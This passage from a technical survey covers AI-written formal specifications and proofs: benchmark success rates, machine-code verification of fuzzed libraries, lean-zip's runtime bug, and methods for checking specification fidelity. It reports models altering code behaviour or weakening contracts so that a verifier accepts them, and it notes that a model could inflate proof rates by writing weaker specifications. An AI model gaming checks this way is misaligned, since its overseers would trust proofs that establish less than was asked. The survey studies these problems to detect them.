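| Study | Model or agent | Starting point | Tries per task | Success |
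|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Three models from 2024–25 | C code with a description or contract | 1 | 31.4% |
| Yao | GPT-5.4 | Lean specification | Up to 50 model calls | 95.0% |
| Sosso and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | English description | Several agent runs | 59 of 161 |
| Sosso and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Sound Lean specification | 1 agent run | 70 of 78 |
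| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | English description | 1 | 6.76% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Verus specification and code | 1 | 13.82% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Specification and code, in Lean | Up to 40 submissions | 1,325 of 1,325 |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Verus specification and code, 50 longest proofs | Up to 10 | 49 of 50 |

The October result comes from Asymptotic, a company that uses Rust-Prover on customers' code. It accepted a proof only if the theorem was unchanged, the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and the proof passed again in a clean copy of the project. The checks on the translated specifications were weaker. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007, and AI agents reviewed the rest, some only by sample, and found none that were wrong or weakened. The benchmark's Verus proofs were already public, so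 Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training, which could have helped it on the Verus task. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy, but remembering an invariant from the Verus proofs might still have helped.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between 13.82% and 100% comes from the number of attempts. On the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. A single attempt is a poor guide to practical use, because a rejected proof wastes only time and money. The checker makes it safe to keep trying, as long as the model can't change the task.

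More tries don't make up for a model's weakness, however. Serbanuta and colleagues gave several models the same ten theorems at different levels of reasoning effort, with up to ten submissions each. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 of its runs, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50. GPT-6 Luna proved none of the theorems at low effort and eight at the highest. Strelbytska and colleagues saw the same pattern on 40 tasks about how systems such as databases behave over time. Claude Opus 5 solved all of them, usually on the first or second try. The weakest models used all ten tries on nearly every task and solved few or none.

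Models have also improved on unchanged tasks. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the hints removed from working Dafny programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best DafnyBench result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in the vericoding benchmark.

Much of the remaining difference depends on who supplies the specification. In the VeriFast study, the success rate was 24.6% with an English description and 39.9% with the most complete formal contract. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage from formal specifications on 500 real issues from Python projects, although it counted resolved issues rather than accepted proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself,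 it did no better than unaided.

Proof rates are especially hard to interpret when models write their own specifications. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* that a specification that omits an important requirement may be easier to satisfy than a more complete one, which creates more proof obligations. A model could therefore raise its proof rate by writing worse specifications. Their benchmark counts a success only if the specification covers all the listed requirements and the code verifies against it.

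Other studies count success differently. Fan and colleagues counted every output that VeriFast accepted, but the models had changed the code's behaviour in 9% of all outputs and weakened the contract in 4%, so some of the 855 accepted outputs may prove altered code or a weaker contract. CLEVER undercounts successes, because it rejects a sensible specification that interprets an ambiguous description differently from the reference. Sosso and colleagues let Claude Code prove its code against its own specifications and counted the proofs whose specifications were judged to be valid readings of the description. Claude Code succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems. This count is more lenient, because the agent judged the specifications itself, though the researchers inspected its work.

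VeriContest's end-to-end score requires a specification that matches the reference, code that passes the tests within a time limit, and a proof that Verus accepts. GPT-5.5's success rates on the three separate tasks multiply to 7.7%, close to the 6.76% it achieved end to end. If its proofs had always succeeded, the same calculation would give about 56%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues' result removes the proof bottleneck on these problems, but it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would get the specification right, because they started from the benchmark's specifications.

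The problems are also short, with a median of 33 lines of code, and each comes with a precise description. Wesselink and colleagues went further, using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to work on 37 complex published algorithms in Dafny, including a notoriously intricate test of how well connected a graph is. Many of the proofs took a few hours to a few days. A person approved each specification and changed the strategy when the model wasn't making progress, so the results show what a supervised model can do but not how often it would succeed alone.

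## Proofs about whole programs

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. That is about half a working day per line. The proofs for the compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

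Because proofs were so expensive, few people proved anything about ordinary software. Kleppmann expected models to change this by making proofs much cheaper and by writing code that people would rather have proved correct than review themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tried the idea on software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

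### From fuzz test to theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each project in it has entry points, small functions that take a block of bytes from the fuzzer and pass it to the library. An entry point for the C function that finds the largest number in a list might look like this:

```
int entry(const unsigned char *data, size_t size) {
    int n = size / sizeof(int);
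    int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    memcpy(a, data, n * sizeof(int));
    largest(a, n);
    free(a);
    return 0;
}
```

It copies the bytes into a list of whole numbers, calls `largest` and ignores the answer. A fuzzer runs `entry` on one input after another and watches for crashes. The theorem covers all the inputs at once:

∀ *d* : *size*(*d*) < 64 MB ⇒ the program exits normally on input *d*.

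A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that programmers add to stop the program if something is wrong), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the fuzz tests were converted to theorems automatically, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each library.

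The researchers compiled the entry points and their libraries for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set. The theorem is about the resulting machine instructions, not the C code. A formal model defines how each instruction changes registers and memory, and includes the parts of Linux that the program relies on. Claude had to prove in Rocq that no permitted input can make the compiled program crash. Loops need invariants, as in the Dafny function `Sum`, but here the invariants have to describe registers and memory addresses because machine code has no named variables.

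In the example above, the proof would fail at the instruction that loads the first element of the list. Claude would have to show that the element's address lies inside the list, but the list is empty when the input has fewer than four bytes. The failed proof therefore reveals a bug, since `largest` reads memory outside the list on such an input. Once a patch makes the function handle an empty list, Claude can complete the proof.

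A fuzzer would find this bug quickly too. But OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem covers only the patched version, so users of the old version get no guarantee.

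### The size of the proofs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project covered 239 entry points and that its proofs run to 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof needed 23 lines per line of C.

Claude's proofs are very long for what they establish. The two ratios use different units, and the gap is wider than it looks because a line of C usually becomes several instructions. The seL4 proof also showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash.

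Nobody has to read the proofs, since Rocq's kernel checks every step. Their length matters mainly because users pay for models by the token. If a line of Rocq takes about ten tokens, which is only a guess, writing 600,000 lines once would take six million tokens, and failed attempts would add to that. Scripts could reduce the total a lot, because proofs about machine code are repetitive and a short program can generate many similar steps.

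The cost of verifying each program should fall as the number of programs grows. Many C programs use the same routines to allocate and copy memory, so a proof about one of these routines can serve all of them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project that aims for this kind of reuse. The project uses leading models, guided by human experts, to build a framework for programs that use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Stronger models should also make fewer failed attempts, as the improvement from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 on the Rust-Prover theorems suggests.

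Maintenance may have the opposite effect. A new release of a library, or even the same source code compiled with different settings, produces different instructions, so it needs a new proof. The work this takes will depend on how much of the old proof the model can reuse.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorem about `entry` would still hold if `largest` returned the smallest number in the list, because the entry point ignores the answer. The 239 real theorems would also hold if functions returned wrong results, except where an assertion happens to check them. The theorems show that the programs don't crash, which is valuable for libraries that read files from strangers, since attackers often exploit memory errors. But not crashing is only a small part of what a specification usually requires.

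The theorems also cover only the chosen entry points. A library may have functions that none of its fuzz tests call, and even a function that a test calls may be safe only because of how the test calls it. Suppose the patch in the example had instead made `entry` return early if the list is empty. The theorem would then be provable, but any other program that passed an empty list to `largest` could still crash.

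The size limit makes the proof easier. In `entry`, an 8 GB input would contain too many numbers for a C integer to count, so `n` could become negative and the program would probably crash. Inputs under 64 MB can't cause this. The proofs also assume a fixed amount of memory. `entry` doesn't check whether `malloc` failed, which happens when the machine runs out of memory, so a program that is safe in the model could crash on a smaller or busier machine.

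OpenNET lists three further gaps. The proofs don't cover programs with several threads, where race conditions can occur. They don't cover dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts and may get a different version from the one in the proof. They also assume the hardware behaves as its model does.

Most servers and personal computers have x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V ones. A theorem about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't carry over to the x86 or ARM versions, because the compiler produces different instructions for each. The bug fixes apply to those versions too, because they change the source code. The hundreds of fixes may therefore be more useful than the theorems to someone who runs one of these libraries on an ordinary server.

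Other groups have since produced proofs for the more common processors. On 30 October 2026, Leip announced a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of a 64-bit x86 program on Linux, which Zellic and V12 believe is the first of its kind to be published. RISC-V was the easier place to start because the x86 instruction set is harder to model.

### Proving that the results are right

Two smaller results from the Anthropic project are closer to the problem of checking code against a specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is a much stronger claim than the absence of crashes, because a function that returned the wrong bytes would not conform. The standard is a good kind of specification to start from, because people wrote it long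 before this project and many programs already depend on it. But it is written in English, so the proof still relies on a formal version of it.

For its second result, the project generated a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and used Verus to prove that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs on which they differed. OpenNET describes these differences as known edge cases.

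A proved interpreter can give different results from CPython, the program it is supposed to match, because Verus compares the interpreter with a formal description of Python's behaviour, not with CPython itself. If the proof is sound, the differences must come from the description or from something else the proof assumes. Only running the two programs side by side could reveal them.

Google researchers went further in November by proving security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). They worked on its unmodified machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. These properties include two that a library can lack even if it runs for years without crashing. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read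 earlier messages, and post-compromise security means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

A person guided one agent as it wrote the specifications in Lean, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel could check it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 instruction definitions, which people have to trust. At Depierre's maximum of 400 lines an hour, reading those 26,000 lines once would take 65 hours, and formal definitions are probably slower to read than ordinary code. That is a lot of work but feasible, and another project could reuse the instruction definitions.

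### The trusted base

Those 26,000 lines are part of the project's trusted base. The compression library lean-zip gives an unusually clear example of what can go wrong there. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, built it between February and April 2026 in about 660 sessions with Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Agents wrote both the code and the proofs. One of the main theorems is that, for every input *d* under 1 GiB and every compression level *l*,

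*decompress*(*compress*(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the library compresses anything, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files that another program compressed or that an attacker damaged on purpose. The library's further proofs about the compression format and its checksums narrow these gaps.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the lean-zip library. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with memory checkers attached, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults.

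The first was in the archive parser, the part of the library that reads ZIP files. A ZIP file's header contains the size of the compressed data. The parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the real length of the file, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The proofs did not rule this out because there were no theorems about the archive parser.

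The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime asks for *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. Computers store such sizes in 64 bits, so totals of 2⁶⁴ or more wrap round to small numbers. For the largest possible *n*,

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. Again, a 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the fault. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then, and even programs with correct proofs were vulnerable, because Lean's proofs assume that the runtime is correct.

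The two faults need different remedies. Someone could prove theorems about the archive parser, as Morrison's agents did for the rest of the library. A parser that compared the claimed size with the file's real length would also have blocked both attacks. But no additional theorem about lean-zip's Lean code could have exposed the fault in the runtime. The blog post compares the results to the Csmith study of C compilers, in which Yang and colleagues found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and none in its verified optimisation passes.

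A proof about the machine code would have covered the runtime, because a statically linked program contains the runtime's instructions along with its own. The proof would have failed at the addition that wraps around. Covering the runtime is one of the main arguments for verifying machine code. Leip adds that such a proof doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs and that the same method works for programs in many languages. But people have to trust a model of the processor and the operating system. A mistake in that model could undermine every proof that uses it, though many projects can share the model and test it against real processors.

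Proofs about a copy of the program are at the other extreme. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to accept the result. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code the project set out to cover. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

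The theorems are about the Lean copies, so they apply to Python only as far as the copies are accurate. The evidence for their accuracy is testing. If an agent misread a rare case and the tests didn't include it, the theorem could be true of the copy but false of Python. The bug reports don't have this weakness, because a maintainer can check them by running the faulty case in the real program.

| Project | What the proofs are about | What people must trust besides the proof checker and the theorem |
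|---|---|---|
| CPython copy | Lean versions of C functions | Tests and agent reviews that compare each copy with the original |
| lean-zip | Lean source code | Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler, the operating system and the processor |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | RISC-V machine code | A model of the processor and Linux |
| libsignal | AArch64 machine code | A model of the processor |

### Choosing what to prove

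The OSS-Fuzz project could take its theorems from existing fuzz tests, but newly generated code usually has none, so someone has to decide which parts of a program should have theorems. That person can easily miss a risky part, as happened with the lean-zip archive parser.

Lean Squad, an experiment from GitHub's research group, gives this decision to agents. The agents study a codebase, choose properties, write the specifications and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human involvement. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that they produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems on three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Unless a codebase is written in Lean, the theorems have to be about a Lean version of it, and as with the copy of CPython, that version may be inaccurate.

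Finding bugs this way takes very little human effort. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but argue that a run like this doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their point also applies to Lean Squad, whose total of 1,200 theorems doesn't show which functions have none. A list of those functions would be more useful to someone deciding what still needs to be read, and an agent could easily produce one.

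## Whether the formal specification says what was meant

Listing the functions that lack theorems would not show whether the existing theorems are about the right thing. Specification fidelity is the degree to which a formal specification matches what the person meant. It matters more when a model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, because the verifier then checks the model's code only against the model's own version of the task. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between an informal request and a program's exact behaviour the "intent gap", and expects progress on it to determine "whether AI makes software more reliable or merely more abundant".

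Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the problem with the task of finding the largest number in a list. In Dafny, their example amounts to this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

`MaxCorrect` should define a correct answer, but it accepts any number that isn't negative. The method returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and Dafny accepts it with a valid proof because 0 ≥ 0.

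The same predicate rejects some correct answers. The largest number in the list −5, −2 is −2, which is negative. If someone replaced the body with a correct search for the largest number, Dafny would therefore reject the method. The right predicate is

```
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
```

Vempaty and colleagues found a similar real case in an early draft of their system. The postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the code satisfied it by returning 0.

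An impossible assumption can also make a specification worthless. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the study *FaithformBench*, which gave translation models deliberately wrong mathematics to put into Lean. One step claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model Kimina translated the step but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement covers no cases and Lean can prove it. A function's specification has the same flaw if no input can meet its precondition. Tolmach and Klaus report that all the specially trained translation models in the study made silent changes of this kind, and that the problem was worst in those that were best at translating correct statements.

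### What a verification rate measures

Studies often report only the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty and colleagues argue that studies should also report whether the proof has any connection to the stated specification and whether that specification captures the requirement.

They wrote a small program to check the connection. It passes a method if at least one of the method's `ensures` clauses uses a predicate or function from the specification. `Max` passes because its clause uses `MaxCorrect`. Without that clause, `Max` would fail even if the specification contained a perfect definition of the largest number, because nothing would connect the code to the definition. The program checks only names, so it also passes a method whose clause uses a predicate that is always true.

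Vempaty and colleagues then reproduced a 2025 system by Li and colleagues in which a model writes Dafny code, the verifier checks it, and a conventional translator turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and took ten samples per problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
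| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples with a postcondition that names a specified predicate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues caution against reading too much into the drop from 99.1% to 1.9%. A postcondition can be meaningful without naming a predicate. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies a function that doubles a number. The prompt, taken word for word from the original paper, also didn't ask for postconditions. Its example showed a method without one, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues fault the use of the acceptance rate to summarise such a system, not the system itself.

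Of the accepted HumanEval samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, which is more informative than the 1.9% figure. For these samples, Dafny proved that the method finishes and performs no illegal operations, but nothing general about its answers. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 samples passed the extended HumanEval+ tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 programs accepted as verified failed a test.

In VCG, Vempaty and colleagues' own system, separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof, and the system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't name a specified predicate. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems. In one set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and in the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. If the proof and the translation into Rust are correct, such a failure means the specification allowed a wrong answer. But the translator, the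 test software or the tests could also be at fault, so these rates are indirect evidence about the specifications.

They may also be too low, because a weak specification goes unnoticed when the model happens to write correct code. In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues checked their specifications directly, and only 535 passed. By this standard, about a third of the 1,545 verified programs had a specification that matched the requirement. The standard is strict because it requires a precondition equivalent to the benchmark's, and a different precondition may be defensible. Even so, hundreds of programs passed the tests with proofs that established something other than what the task asked for.

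### How often the specifications are wrong

Vempaty and colleagues tested only one model. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran four systems with five models on 762 Rust tasks, which produced 13,716 files of code, specification and proof. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, and 7,081 of those contained a function to evaluate. Every task came with a reference specification, so the study could test whether each generated specification was equivalent to it.

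Call the generated precondition and postcondition *P* and *Q*, and the reference ones *P*₀ and *Q*₀. The generated specification promises at least as much as the reference if

*P*₀ ⇒ *P* and *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀.

That is, it accepts every input that the reference accepts and allows only outputs that the reference allows. If the reverse implications also hold, the two are equivalent. In the `Max` example, *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀ fails because *Q* allows 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The reverse also fails, because *Q*₀ allows −2 for the list −5, −2 and *Q* doesn't.

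Wang and colleagues used Verus to try to prove these implications. They also ran each specification on example inputs and outputs, and checked whether its precondition was impossible or its postcondition always true. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. The third check flagged only 104 files. Omissions were much more common. One specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function that returned [9] would satisfy it.

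The remaining 57.7% weren't all wrong, since Verus can fail to prove a true implication. The evidence is firmer for 44.7% of the flagged files (about 24% of all accepted files), where Wang and colleagues found a concrete counterexample or proved that the specification was empty. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were old, so today's rates are probably lower.

The study's warning about comparing models should remain useful for longer. On one system, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's specifications were no closer to the reference specifications. A team that chose between the models by acceptance rate would have learned little about which one's specifications better captured what the tasks meant.

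Some of the disagreements came from errors in the references. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted specifications for that task, from five models, did. After they corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

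*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse reference in CLEVER, the set of Lean problems where Sosso and colleagues questioned 80 of 161 references. The task is to compute a triangle's area from its base and height. The reference should require an area of 0 when the base is 0, and otherwise require that twice the area divided by the base equals the height. Because of a misplaced bracket, the whole requirement applies only when the base is 0, so an answer of 999 satisfies it for a base of 2 and a height of 3.

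Newer models seem to write better specifications, at least for short problems. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, given some general guidance, wrote specifications that it judged valid for 157 of CLEVER's 161 problems. It could prove only 56 of them equivalent to the reference, partly because some references were faulty. When asked for every sensible reading of the descriptions of the 105 unmatched problems, it produced 290 candidate specifications, of which only 15 matched.

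An equivalence proof can also be vacuous, because the generated specification and the reference are equivalent if both are impossible to satisfy. Someone commissioning new software usually has no reference, so equivalence is mainly useful for studying models. In practice, people need other ways to catch a bad specification.

### Running the specification on examples

A computer can often run a postcondition as code that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. Xie and colleagues built a tool for their VeriContest benchmark, Post2Exe, that runs postconditions this way to check that they accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues included Post2Exe among the checks they ran on their specifications.

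The choice of wrong outputs matters. The table shows how three faulty specifications for the largest number would treat four proposed outputs for the list 5, 3, 7.

| Proposed output | Right answer? | "The result isn't negative" | "The result is in the list" | "No element exceeds the result" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0 | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
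| 5 | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 8 | No | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

An output of 0 exposes only the specification that Vempaty and colleagues describe. The other two specifications each contain half of the correct definition, and either half rejects 0. An output of 5 exposes one of them, and an output of 8 exposes the other. In a good set of wrong outputs, therefore, each output breaks only one requirement.

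Wang and colleagues tested such examples on 943 specifications that they had altered, each by making a precondition or postcondition stricter or looser. The examples exposed 81.8% of the altered specifications. Some changes went undetected because the invalid inputs broke several requirements at once. In one task, the researchers deleted the requirement that a number *N* be positive. Every invalid input also broke a remaining requirement, such as the one that an array have length *N*, so the altered specification still rejected them all.

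The examples exposed none of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter. The right outputs came from running a correct program that Verus had proved also met the stricter postcondition, so those outputs satisfied it too. This error is mostly harmless to someone using only that program, because the proof covers everything they asked for and more. It could become a problem later if the stricter postcondition ruled out another acceptable way of writing the program.

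Preconditions need their own examples, to check that they accept the inputs people expect to use. Nair and colleagues show why with a function that must take any integer *x* and return some integer greater than *x*. They wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, which is a perfect score on the usual measures, but whose precondition no input could satisfy. They wrote this case by hand, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

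Nair and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of specifications that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 350 Lean problems using four procedures. On the 189 problems from the VERINA benchmark, between 85% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed. It is unclear how many captured the requirement, because the software that ran the examples reported errors in 357 of the 756 attempts. Structural similarity to a reference specification didn't reliably show this either. A specification for integer square roots scored only 0.435 out of 1, although Lean could prove it equivalent to the reference. When Nair and colleagues compared the procedures on only the 32 VERINA problems where they could measure similarity for all four, one procedure fell from second place to fourth.

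Examples can also guide a model while it writes the specification. In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) have a model define the whole requirement in terms of smaller pieces and then define each piece in turn. After each step, a solver checks whether the unfinished specification can still agree with a few known examples, treating undefined pieces as unknown. In one task, the program must say where to put a bomb that clears every wall in its row and column of a grid. The grid's rows and columns are numbered from one. If the model numbers them from zero, an example with a single cell at (1, 1) contradicts its definition of a valid position, and the solver reports this before the model has defined what the bomb does.

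With GPT-4.1-mini and three examples per problem, Expecto produced good specifications for 103 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, compared with 86 for the best version of an earlier method. On 127 harder problems, it produced 59, compared with 24. The standard was lenient, since a specification counted as good if it accepted all the right outputs in the benchmark and rejected more than half of a set of probably wrong ones.

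Specifications that were too weak accounted for 42 of Expecto's 61 failures on HumanEval+ and 51 of its 68 on the harder problems. This is unsurprising, since its three examples were all correct. Correct examples can expose a specification that is too strict, but not one that is only too weak, because such a specification accepts them all. Adding a few wrong outputs, chosen like those in the table above, would probably help more than adding correct ones.

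People can choose such examples without knowing any formal notation. Someone who can't read Dafny can still say that for the list 5, 3, 7, the answer 7 is right and 5 and 8 are wrong. But if the model also supplies the examples, it may repeat the misunderstanding that made the specification wrong.

### Translating the specification back

Another remedy is to translate the formal text back into ordinary language. *New open tool*, by fernanda, describes claimcheck, which uses models to translate formal statements into English without showing them the original requirement. It then compares the English with the requirement and flags any disagreement. The tool comes from the makers of lemmafit, a verification product for Claude Code.

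For the `Max` example, the translation would be something like "the result is not negative". Anyone who had asked for the largest number would notice the problem at once. The translator should not see the request, because if it were told that the specification was meant to describe the largest number, it might read that meaning into the predicate's name and overlook what the predicate contains.

The method should work less well on the triangle example. A faithful English translation would have to make clear that the whole requirement applies only when the base is 0, and ordinary sentences easily blur such distinctions. The impossible assumption in the Kimina example would be even harder to catch. "If *x* is a natural number and 3ˣ = 5" is an accurate translation, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to notice that no such number exists. A solver is therefore better suited to finding impossible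 assumptions.

claimcheck also depends on a model to compare the two English texts. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Clover, an earlier system from 2023, combined back-translation with formal checks. It compared a program's code, formal annotations and ordinary-language documentation. Each pair had to agree in both directions, which made six checks. On its own benchmark, Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs and rejected all the incorrect ones. The verifier compared the code with the annotations, but the comparisons with ordinary language were weaker. Consistency can't reveal a misunderstanding that all three descriptions share. For example, if a model took "largest" to mean largest in absolute value and wrote all three that way, they would agree.

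In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) tries to find misunderstandings by having two models formalise the same request without seeing the program or each other's work. Software then searches for a case where the two versions disagree or the requirements contradict each other. The person who made the request doesn't have to read either version, only to answer a question about a particular case.

One of Shashank's test requests was for an online shop's checkout function. Orders of $50 or more ship free, and adding to the cart must never lower the total. These rules conflict because a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. Three models each detected the conflict and resolved it differently, and each model's program passed the tests that model had written. Shashank's method found these two carts before any code existed and asked which rule should take priority.

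Shashank planted a conflict in each of ten such tasks, and the method found nine of them in advance. The resulting programs broke 33 requirements. The models' own tests passed in all 33 cases, while Shashank's method wrongly certified three. The comparison favors the method because the tasks contained the kind of fault it looks for. The three mistakes still show a limit of the method, since they all came from one task in which both formal versions and all three programs had misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Adding another reading of that phrase removed the mistakes.

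In nine of the ten tasks, the three models resolved the planted conflict the same way, so agreement between models is weak evidence of what a person meant. In the array example from Wang and colleagues, five models agreed on a requirement that the reference had wrongly omitted, but someone still had to judge whether the models or the reference was right.

### A notation that people can confirm

Translation would be unnecessary if people could read the formal specification themselves. Astrogator tries to make this possible for Ansible, a language system administrators use to configure computers. Astrogator's formal specifications resemble ordinary sentences so that administrators can check whether a specification matches the change they intend. The system then works out what a model's Ansible code would do and compares that with the specification.

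Ansible code depends on many details of the system it runs on, such as how a particular kind of machine installs software. Astrogator keeps these details in a knowledge base, which shortens the specifications that people have to read. But the knowledge base must then be trusted too, since a wrong entry could make the verifier accept the wrong code.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure the verifier's performance, not whether administrators would notice a specification that didn't match what they meant. A sentence in familiar words can also have a formal meaning slightly different from the one a reader assumes. This is easier to manage in a language for a narrow subject, because it needs few terms and its designers can give each one a single precise meaning. But someone has to build such a language for each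 subject, as with the small languages that Tomassetti proposes, and it wouldn't help with an unusual request outside that subject.

### What is left for people to decide

Kleppmann accepts that once proofs become easy to produce, the difficulty will lie in the specification, and regards this as progress. Reading and writing formal specifications still takes expertise and careful thought, but writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Kleppmann also expects models to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. People could then state the properties they want without having to read the code.

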